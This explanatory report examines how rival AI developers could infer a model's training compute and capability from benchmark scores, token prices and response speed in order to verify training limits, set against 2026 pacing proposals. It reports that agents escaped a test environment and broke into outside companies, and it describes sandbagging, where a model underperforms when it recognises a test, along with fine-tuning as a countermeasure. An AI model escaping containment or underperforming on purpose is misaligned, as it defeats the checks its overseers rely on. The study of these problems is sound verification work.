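# Inferring a rival's training scale and capabilities from its released AI models

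## What a training limit restricts and what a released model reveals

Post-release inference means working out how a company trained an AI model, or what the model can do, from the public product alone. Analysts and competitors already do this out of commercial curiosity. It would matter much more if AI developers agreed to limit their training, because each would want to know whether the others were complying.

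In the simplest case, two developers agree on a limit, and some months later one of them releases a new model. The other can pay for access, question the model, time its replies and look up its price, but it cannot inspect the rival's data centres or logs. Whether it can tell if the rival kept the limit depends partly on how good its measurements are and partly on what the two agreed to limit, because some quantities are much easier to infer from a finished product than others.

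### What goes into training compute

The models discussed here are large language models. A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. The model's size is its number of parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Customers also pay by the token.

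Developers train a model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters to make those predictions slightly more accurate. Post-training then turns the model into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software scores the attempts, then adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well.

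Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, a short formula gets close:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters used for each token, and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes 2, because the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running total. Learning from the prediction takes another 4, because the software does two more rounds of multiplying and adding, one to carry the error back through the model and one to work out the correction to each parameter.

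A model with 400 billion parameters active for each token, trained on 40 trillion tokens of text, needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 10^26. A model half that size trained on twice the text needs the same amount. Because training compute depends on both numbers, an outsider who knows the exact number of active parameters still can't calculate it without knowing how much text was used.

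Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N should count only the "active" parameters, meaning those used for each token. If the model above had 2 trillion parameters in total and used 400 billion per token, N would be 400 billion. Using the total by mistake would give 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the compute the developer used.

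The formula also omits the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Each token takes 2N operations to generate and another 6N to train on, and an attempt that the developer discards still uses the 2N. The small experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one are left out too. Whoever drafts a limit has to decide which of these to count. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to move compute into post-training.

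### Three quantities to limit

The most familiar training limit is a compute ceiling, which bans training runs above a set number of FLOP. Some laws already set compute thresholds, but developers may cross them if they take on extra reporting and safety duties. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California's count includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

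A training limit set at a fixed number of FLOP quickly becomes outdated. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) put the growth in training compute at about 4 to 5 times a year over the previous decade. They cited estimates of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26 in April 2025, and forecast 103 to 306 above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028 (both are 90% intervals). If rivals agreed to cap training at the size of the largest run of the day and this growth continued, a company that ignored the cap could train with 16 to 25 times the permitted compute two years later. The temptation to break the agreement would grow every year, but so would the size of the likely breach, and a twentyfold breach ought to be much easier to notice than one of 20%.

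Kumar and Manning also look at thresholds that move with the field, such as one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. The number of models above such a threshold stays fairly steady, at a median of 14 to 16 a year. But if a moving threshold were used as a training limit, a rival checking compliance would have to estimate the compute of two models, the suspect one and the one that sets the threshold.

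A capability ceiling limits what a model can do rather than how much compute is used to train it. To check it, a rival has to estimate the model's capability, presumably from tests. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index as one possible measure. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A capability ceiling is closer than a compute ceiling to what people worry about, and to what a customer can observe, because a customer uses the capability and never sees the FLOP. A model can easily meet one ceiling and exceed the other, because better training data or better algorithms raise capability at the same compute. So does distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher".

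The last possibility is a ceiling on the rate of improvement, which is what most people seem to mean by "slowing down". Here a rival has to estimate the capability of two models and the time between them, and the errors in those estimates combine. Suppose the limit were 10 index points a year, and a company released two models six months apart, so that it could gain 5 points. If each score is uncertain by 2 points either way, and the errors are independent, the difference between the scores is uncertain by about 2.8 points (the square root of 2² + 2²). A measured gain of 7 points would look like a breach, but the true gain could quite easily be 4 or 5. The time between the models is also uncertain, because a release date is when the company chose to sell the model, not when it finished training it. A company could make fast progress look slow by delaying the second release.

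### From a price list to an accusation

With a compute ceiling, the reasoning has to pass through several steps:

observation → model size or capability → training compute → finding of breach → response

The rival starts with an observation, such as a token price, a response time, a benchmark score or a leaked figure. The rival uses it to estimate how large or how capable the model is, and then how much compute went into training. It compares that estimate with the agreed limit, decides whether there was a breach, and then has to act on its conclusion. A breach is training that exceeded the limit, whether or not the developer released the resulting model.

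The early steps are easier for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and count its parameters. A closed model is available only through an app or an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text without exposing the parameters, so its size must also be estimated. In both cases the amount of training text is hidden unless the developer discloses it, and any error in estimating that amount causes a proportional error in the compute estimate, since C is a product.

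Small errors in an estimate can change whether a model appears to comply with a training limit. Training the earlier model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a limit of 10^26. Training it on 42 trillion tokens would take 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP and break the agreement. To detect that breach, a rival would need to know the developer's token count to within 5%, and no outsider could estimate it that precisely from the released model. An outsider might detect a large breach, but the larger the error in its estimates, the larger the breach would have to be.

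A rival can check a capability ceiling directly from test scores, without estimating training compute. But those scores may understate the developer's capabilities, because customers don't always get the best model it has trained. They may get a smaller model trained to imitate the best one, or the best model behind filters that block certain requests.

If a company trains past the limit and keeps the model for its own researchers, its rivals have nothing to measure. Even companies that do release models do much of their computing out of rivals' view. For their forecast, Kumar and Manning assume that training publicly released models takes 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the two years after, with the rest going to uses such as research experiments and serving customers. Those shares are assumptions borrowed from another analysis, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But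 if they are even roughly right, released models are evidence about less than half of the industry's AI compute.

### The limits on offer in 2026

Companies began to talk seriously about limits in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

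The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not propose a limit. The tools are needed first because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. The companies therefore have to slow down together, and as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out, that requires a way for each to verify that the others are keeping to the agreement.

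AI Futures Project followed in August with numerical proposals. The first is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies spend 100% of their compute on serving outside customers. This is the only proposal that sets a hard numerical limit on frontier training, which is zero. A milder version would reserve perhaps 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results the companies publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. This would restrict the speed of training more than its size, because a company using 5% of its chips could, in 20 months, do as much computing as its whole fleet does in one month, and could put all of it into a single large run. The remaining proposals would bar companies from automating AI research with any model that finished training less than about nine months earlier, or would cap the risk of catastrophe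 at about 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

Hardly any of this would be visible in a released model. A chatbot's answers don't show what share of its maker's chips were serving customers last spring, or how old the model was that helped write the training code. AI Futures Project doesn't claim that they do, and relies mainly on auditors with extensive access inside the companies. But it lists the kinds of access an auditor might have, starting with "only publicly-available information", and counts representatives of other companies among the possible auditors. Combining the two gives post-release inference by a rival, the cheapest and least intrusive arrangement on the list.

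In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This would cap the rate of improvement, but he gives no figure. The closest he comes is saying he wants to go from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", a passage quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He compared the idea to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Those treaties worked in part because each side could count the other's silos by satellite, without asking permission, and it is far from clear that AI companies have an equally good way to check on each other. Amodei would rely on outside evaluators working inside each company.

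*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the speed limit as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models. This would restrict how a company uses a model it has already trained, but not how large its next model may be.

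Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. To detect that delay from the release date, a rival would need to know when Anthropic would otherwise have released the model.

Between the two essays, on September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and a committee of the board. None of them limits compute, capability or pace. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,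 interprets as telling the companies to police themselves.

As of early December 2026, no AI companies have announced a binding agreement with one another to limit training, and there is no settled idea of what one would contain. Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* in mid-November that the trouble with pacing is that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it.

The most concrete suggestion since then came from Pachocki, who published the history of OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. He suggested a series of "common limits", set partly by loss. Every company would promise to stay below the next limit until it had passed a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its own models. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published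 the company's own loss curve but listed drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

A more basic difficulty for a rival is that loss describes the raw model, before reinforcement learning, while companies sell the model after it. The two curves are public only because two companies chose to publish them, and a company that meant to cheat could publish a false one. Someone who doubted a published curve would have to test the finished product instead.

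## Measuring a rival's capabilities with benchmarks

An outsider testing a finished model will mostly use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually the percentage the model gets right. Anyone with an API account can run one, and developers publish many results. The scores are direct evidence of whether a model exceeds a capability ceiling, but to check a compute ceiling, the outsider also has to estimate training FLOP from them, which is much harder.

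### Combining benchmarks into one score

No single benchmark stays useful for long. A benchmark can't rank models that all score near zero or all score near 100%, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no informative benchmark in common.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They give each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, both on the same scale, much as a chess site can rate both players and puzzles. The expected score is then

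score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. As C rises above D, the score climbs and then flattens out towards 100%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The curve is steep if they are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

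Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one, and nobody has run either model on the other test. Model M scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. Converting each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)) undoes the S-curve and gives α(C − D), where α is the benchmark's slope, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. On the easy benchmark, A gets 1.39 and M gets 2.20, a difference of 0.81. If that benchmark's slope is 0.1, M is 8.1 points more capable than A. On the hard benchmark, M gets −1.39 and B gets 0. If the slope there is 0.2, B is 6.9 points more capable than M, and therefore 15 points more capable than A.

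The difficulties cancelled out of that calculation, but the slopes did not, and three models are too few to estimate them. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, by choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Epoch AI has since expanded the index to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and drops any model with fewer than four scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scales the other models to match.

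Scores near the top of a benchmark are a poor guide to capability, because a few lucky answers can look like real progress. If M had scored 91% on the easy test instead of 90%, its estimated capability would rise by 1.2 points, whereas a change from 50% to 51% would raise it by only 0.4.

### The trend, and two models above it

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on the index from then until the summer of 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. Extended to the second week of November 2026, it reaches 168.

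Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that week, and Epoch's November 11 newsletter reported that it scored a record 174 on the index. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within days, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists them as the top two models on the index.

Fable 5.2 was 6 points above the trend line, or about five months early. The gap is less surprising given Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model that week, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1 and put the score at the very edge of what the old trend allows.

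No rate limit was in force, but a rival could have used these numbers to check compliance with one. A limit of 14 points a year, for example, would have allowed each company to gain about 6 points in five months. Epoch's September data put Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, at 162.5. Fable 5.2 scored 174 five months later, a gain of 11.5 points. Fable 5's score is uncertain by a little over 3 points either way. If the same is true of Fable 5.2, and the errors are independent, the gain is uncertain by about 4.6 points. Even the low end, 6.9 points, is more than the limit would have allowed.

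That looks like a breach, and a real gain of that size would be one if the limit were on the rate of improvement. But a rival could not tell from the gain whether Anthropic had used more compute, found better methods, or done the same research faster. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At that pace a company could jump above the trend without a larger training run, so a rival holding it to a compute ceiling would learn very little from the jump.

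A rival could also wait for several releases and check whether benchmark scores start rising faster. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data, in which they knew when progress had sped up. With a moderate amount of noise in the scores, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. At that average rate, if 10 of 100 companies were cheating and the method caught all 10, it would also flag about 34 of the 90 honest ones, so more than three in four accusations would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation.

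The method can also miss real changes. When applied to historical data, it showed that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in the spring of 2024, just short of its threshold of 2.

### Why a model's score changes after release

Another weakness of comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 is that their scores come from different versions of the index. Epoch re-estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

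Suppose that, in the worked example, results from newer models lead Epoch to lower the slope of the hard benchmark from 0.2 to 0.15. B's lead over M then grows from 6.9 points to 9.2, although B's answers haven't changed. The newest and hardest benchmarks are the most prone to such revisions, because few models have done well on them and so their difficulty is poorly known. They are also the most useful for telling the best models apart.

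Grok 4's score rose from 145.9 in an early version of the index to 146.9 in September 2026, a change too small to matter. GPT-6 Astra's rose more, from the 166 Lee gave it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 on Epoch's index by November. If Fable 5's score also needed to rise by 3 points, the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 would shrink from 11.5 points to 8.5. With an uncertainty of 4.6 points, the true gain could then be under 4, and the apparent breach would be within the margin of error.

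The companies could avoid some of this by agreeing to compare models only within a single version of the index, scoring the old and new models together. Freezing the index when they sign would be simpler, but its benchmarks would saturate within a few years, and then every company would seem to comply. Somebody therefore has to keep adding harder tests, and whoever chooses them will have some influence over which companies are in breach.

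### From capability to training compute

In 2025, inferring a model's training compute from its benchmark scores looked fairly promising. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plotted scores against compute on two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter.

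An outsider could use the GPQA trend line to estimate compute from a model's score, but the estimate would be crude. Six percentage points correspond to half of a tenfold step in compute, or a factor of √10, so if a developer's unusually good data raised its model's score by 6 points, the compute estimate would be about 3.2 times the true value. Denain also had to leave out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimate for them, and the best models are the ones a training limit concerns.

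GPQA Diamond is now of historical interest. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's June 2026 models reached 94% on it and that Anthropic considers it saturated. A model trained with more compute could score at most 6 points higher.

The ECI gets around saturation but not a second problem, algorithmic progress. Developers find better training methods and data, so each year they need less compute to reach a given capability. This was already visible in Denain's data, where newer models beat older ones that had used the same compute.

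Ho and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple equation:

C = k ln F + b

C is again capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because Meta trained each family with a single recipe. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

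These are the paper's own units, but they can be roughly converted to ECI points. The two models that fix the index are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit is about 24 points. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units, or about 9 points. By this conversion, the 3-point revision to GPT-6 Astra's score would alone double an outsider's estimate of its training compute.

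### How fast methods improve

The factor of 6 is a central estimate, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 3.1 family implies a factor of 20, while the two older families imply 4 or 5, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. They got a factor of 9 when they looked at the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable models. Earlier work, which covered only pretraining up to 2023, found a factor of about 3.

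Estimates are higher still for "catch-up" progress, the yearly fall in the compute anyone needs to match an existing capability. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, because followers know it is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. In an informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 60 or 16 a year, depending on how the results were averaged. Critics argued that the method was unreliable because the factor for individual capability levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000. They added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models reach their scores partly by using more compute on each answer, which makes training look more efficient than it is.

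The analyst replied that the exact number was indeed doubtful and that a better overall guess was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The main critic agreed that 3 was too low, and made a forecast for one capability level that works out to about 13. The two were therefore closer than the argument suggested, but an interval from 2 to 200 is far too wide to check a training limit.

Suppose the compute ceiling is 10^26 FLOP and a company is known to have trained its last model with 4 × 10^25. A year later it releases a model that is 0.55 units more capable, the normal yearly gain in the data Ho and colleagues used. With k at 0.168, that gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26. Better methods account for part of that and extra compute for the rest, but we can't work out how much each contributed from the score.

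| Assumed yearly gain from better methods | Growth in compute needed to explain the score | Estimated training compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8.8× | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | breach |
| 6× | 4.4× | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | breach |
| 16× | 1.7× | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | within the limit |
| 60× | 0.4× | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | within the limit |

The same score from the same model gives a compute estimate of three and a half times the limit or less than a fifth of it, depending on a number that researchers disagree on. The table also understates the method's uncertainty, because it holds k fixed. With the values of k from the individual Llama families, the 26 could be anything from 16 to 98.

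A rival developer is in a better position than an academic to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark results, because it knows what its own methods can do. If its best training method would need 5 × 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, it has some reason to suspect that the other company used about that much. But the other company can always answer that its researchers found a more efficient method, and it has a legitimate reason to keep that method secret.

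### When a score misstates capability

All of this assumes that the score is accurate. Companies normally want high scores, so the usual worry is that scores are inflated. A capability ceiling would give any company over it a reason to want low scores instead. A model that solves a hard problem its developer has never seen has shown that it has the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability, have been badly tested or be performing below its ability on purpose.

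If a model's training data contains the test questions or close copies, a problem called contamination, the model may recall the answers, which inflates its score. Developers can also tune a model to a particular benchmark, or publish only its best results. Evaluators usually respond by testing on questions that are not public. Epoch keeps a private set of problems for its FrontierMath benchmark, runs many evaluations itself and reports the results whatever they are. A company testing a rival's model could also use its own private questions, but it would have to send them through the rival's API and could not count on their staying secret. Private questions also get less outside scrutiny. Epoch found errors in 43% of the problems in the lower three tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, and now rescales the scores to allow for them.

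Weak prompting makes a model look less capable than it is. A model working on a long task depends on a harness, the software that presents the task to it and carries out its actions. EconoTimes (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the foundation that runs the test and 99.9% with a different one. A rival who saw only the first score would underestimate the model. Testers can reduce this error by trying several harnesses and keeping the best result, but they can never be sure that a better harness doesn't exist.

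Benchmark scores also depend on inference-time effort, the compute that a model spends on answering. In early data from Epoch AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no extended reasoning got 36% on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition. With up to about 32,000 tokens of reasoning, it got 78%, and its index score was 4.4 points higher. The trained parameters were the same, but an outsider who assumes roughly 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute could mistake the difference for three times the training compute.

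Epoch now takes each model's best score across effort settings, which is right for estimating a capability ceiling. The newsletter *AI #172* goes further, arguing that safety evaluations should keep adding compute until it stops helping. This gets expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model, at its highest setting, wrote 275 million tokens during the firm's tests, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models, and that each task took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54. A well-funded competitor could easily pay for this. A harder problem is that a company could sell a model with a low maximum effort setting and use much more effort internally.

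A single score also hides specialisation. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1, two points behind it overall, scored 167 on software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) traces the software advantage through most generations of Anthropic's models. The choice of benchmarks can therefore determine which company ranks ahead. Epoch's index put Astra above Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it 5 points below on the firm's own index. Setting a separate limit for each skill would help if the drafters knew which skills to worry about. A model built almost entirely for AI research could matter most despite a modest overall score.

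High scores don't guarantee useful work either. When Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff, none of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The hardest case is deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. A developer could train a model to give worse answers when a prompt resembles a known benchmark, or to show its full ability only when the prompt contains a password. A model might also do badly on purpose without its developer's knowledge, if it recognised a test and had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. To an outside tester, all of these look like a real lack of ability.

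Commercial pressure limits how much a company can hide its model's abilities. A model that is bad at everything doesn't sell, and if it did badly on coding tests but well on customers' code, the customers would notice. The danger is greater in areas that few customers need, where poor performance wouldn't hurt sales. Ordinary safeguards can already keep a rival from measuring what a model can do. Anthropic sells one underlying model both as Fable, which has strict filters, and as Mythos, which has looser filters for approved users. Mowshowitz gives scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 on Program Bench, but Fable's filters block the tasks. A rival with an ordinary account therefore could not have measured that ability, although nobody was hiding it.

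Fresh questions in an unfamiliar format defeat the cruder kinds of sandbagging, which depend on the model recognising a benchmark. The best available way to counter the other kinds is to fine-tune the model briefly on correctly solved examples of the task. A model that already has the skill should recover it after a few examples, while one that lacks it has to learn from scratch. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. With a closed model, the tester must use the developer's fine-tuning service, if there is one, and the developer decides what the service accepts and which model it trains.

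## Estimating model size from token prices and response speed

If benchmark scores can't determine a model's training compute, an outsider can try to estimate N in the formula C ≈ 6ND. N is the number of parameters active for each token. It affects how much hardware the model needs to run, and therefore the price of a token and the speed of a reply, which anyone can observe. A developer that trains its model to do badly on tests still has to pay for that hardware.

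### How memory limits speed

An AI chip stores a model's parameters in memory and has to read them into its processor every time it runs the model. The model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through the parameters. The rate at which the chip can read its memory, called its bandwidth, therefore limits how fast the model can write:

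tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a peak memory bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second for Nvidia's H100 chip. A server with eight H100s can therefore read about 26 terabytes a second at peak, or about 16 at a more realistic 60% of that. If it generates 100 tokens a second for a customer, it can read at most 160 billion bytes per token. A model stored at one byte per parameter can then have at most 160 billion active parameters.

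Two common techniques raise that bound. Storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, doubles it to 320 billion. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If this yields two tokens per pass on average, the server needs only 50 passes a second to generate 100 tokens, and the bound doubles again to 640 billion.

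An outsider can't see whether a developer uses either technique or which chips it runs, and the chips matter even more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the bandwidth of a rack of 72 newer Nvidia GB200 chips at 576 terabytes a second. Epoch checked its model of serving speeds against 111 test runs of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and found that real systems achieved only about 30% of peak bandwidth, partly because the chips spend time passing data to one another. At that rate, the rack would still achieve about 173 terabytes a second, more than ten times the figure for the H100 server. Epoch also credits the best speculative decoding with roughly a threefold gain.

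Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model's speed as 62.2 tokens a second. The table shows how many parameters the hardware could read per pass at that speed.

| Assumed hardware | Bytes per parameter | Tokens per pass | Upper bound on parameters read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 1 | 1 | 260 billion |
| 8 H100s | 0.5 | 2 | 1 trillion |
| 72 GB200s | 1 | 1 | 2.8 trillion |
| 72 GB200s | 0.5 | 3 | 17 trillion |

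The highest bound is about 65 times the lowest, even though the measured speed is the same in every row. A rival would have to find out what hardware Anthropic uses before it could conclude anything from the speed.

There is also some doubt about which parameters the bound covers. A server answers many customers at once, in a batch, and reads each parameter once for the whole batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters sit in blocks called experts, and different tokens use different ones, so a large batch ends up needing nearly all of them. If each token uses one expert in s, Erdil estimates that a batch of b tokens will read this share of the experts:

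1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

With s = 8, the hardware reads an eighth of the experts for a single request, about 66% for a batch of 8, and about 99% for a batch of 32. On a busy server, speed therefore depends on something close to the model's total parameters. The bound still holds for the active parameters, because the hardware has to read at least those, but it can be much too high. In *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 700 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. A bound equal to its total would be about 19 times N.

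### From a bound to an estimate

A bound gives only the maximum size a model could be, so estimating its actual size requires knowing how speed usually falls as size grows. Speed falls more slowly than the memory calculation suggests, because a developer can spread a larger model over more chips and read its parameters in parallel. Each added chip helps less, since the chips have to exchange results after every step and spend a growing share of their time waiting.

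Erdil finds that for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the best achievable speed falls roughly with the square root of size. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters fit this well, taking 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Given a speed of 400 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rule predicts 135 for the 70-billion version and 56 for the 405-billion version, consistent with the speeds the fastest providers achieved on Nvidia chips.

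The rule is less useful for estimating size from speed. If speed falls with the square root of size, then the size estimate depends on the square of the speed, so a 40% error in speed roughly doubles or halves the estimate. Sellers also have some control over speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a premium setting that runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster. At that speedup, the square-root rule would make the model appear about six times smaller than in standard mode. An outsider should use the fastest setting on sale, because it comes closest to what the hardware can do.

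### From price to size

A price-based estimate works backwards from what customers pay to what the developer spends, and then to how much hardware that money would rent. Suppose a dense model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, runs on the server with eight H100s. Reading the parameters takes 25 milliseconds, so each pass costs about a hundredth of a cent at Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

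If the server is generating tokens for only one customer, a million tokens cost $111. If it serves 100 customers at once, they share each reading of the parameters and the cost falls to $1.11. The savings end at a batch of about 350 customers, where the arithmetic (2 operations per parameter per token) takes as long as the reading. Beyond that, a million tokens cost about $0.32 regardless of batch size. The same model on the same chips can therefore cost anywhere from $0.32 to $111 per million tokens. Larger batches save developers money but slow down replies, and each developer chooses its own trade-off.

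The other unknown is the profit margin, the share of the price left after paying for the hardware. If a model sells for $10 per million output tokens and the margin is 80%, serving those tokens costs $2. The table shows the model size that a $10 price implies under the same assumptions about the chips. Larger models need more than eight chips, but adding chips doesn't change the cost per token in this simple calculation, because twice as many chips cost twice as much and read memory twice as fast.

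| Profit margin | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 billion | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| 80% | 360 billion | 720 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 90% | 180 billion | 360 billion | 720 billion |

Outside estimates of Anthropic's gross margin in 2026 range from about 70% to almost 90%, which would put serving costs between about 10% and 30% of the price. That range alone changes the estimated model size by a factor of about three.

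The length of customers' requests also affects how fast a model can produce tokens. To write each new token, the model has to read stored data about all the text so far, which takes longer when there is more text. Epoch AI calculated that the world's newest Nvidia chips, running one particular model, could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. An outsider estimating a model's size has to guess how long its customers' requests are.

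Input prices avoid some of these problems. The hardware processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so even one long request keeps its processors busy, and the cost is mostly arithmetic. Each token takes 2 operations per active parameter, and inactive parameters add almost nothing to the cost, so input prices can be used to estimate the number of active parameters, N. If the hardware runs at 65% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, a price of $2.50 per million input tokens implies about 590 billion active parameters at an 80% margin, or about 290 billion at a 90% margin.

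Pope also suggests using the ratio of output to input prices to calculate the batch size instead of guessing it. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and the margin is the same on both, then reading memory takes five times as long as the arithmetic when the model generates output. In the example with 400 billion parameters, that would mean a batch of about 70 instead of the 350 at which the savings end. But Anthropic charges exactly five times as much for output as for input on its Sonnet, Opus and Fable models, which are presumably different sizes, so the ratio looks more like a pricing convention than a reflection of costs.

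### Epoch AI's estimates from 2024

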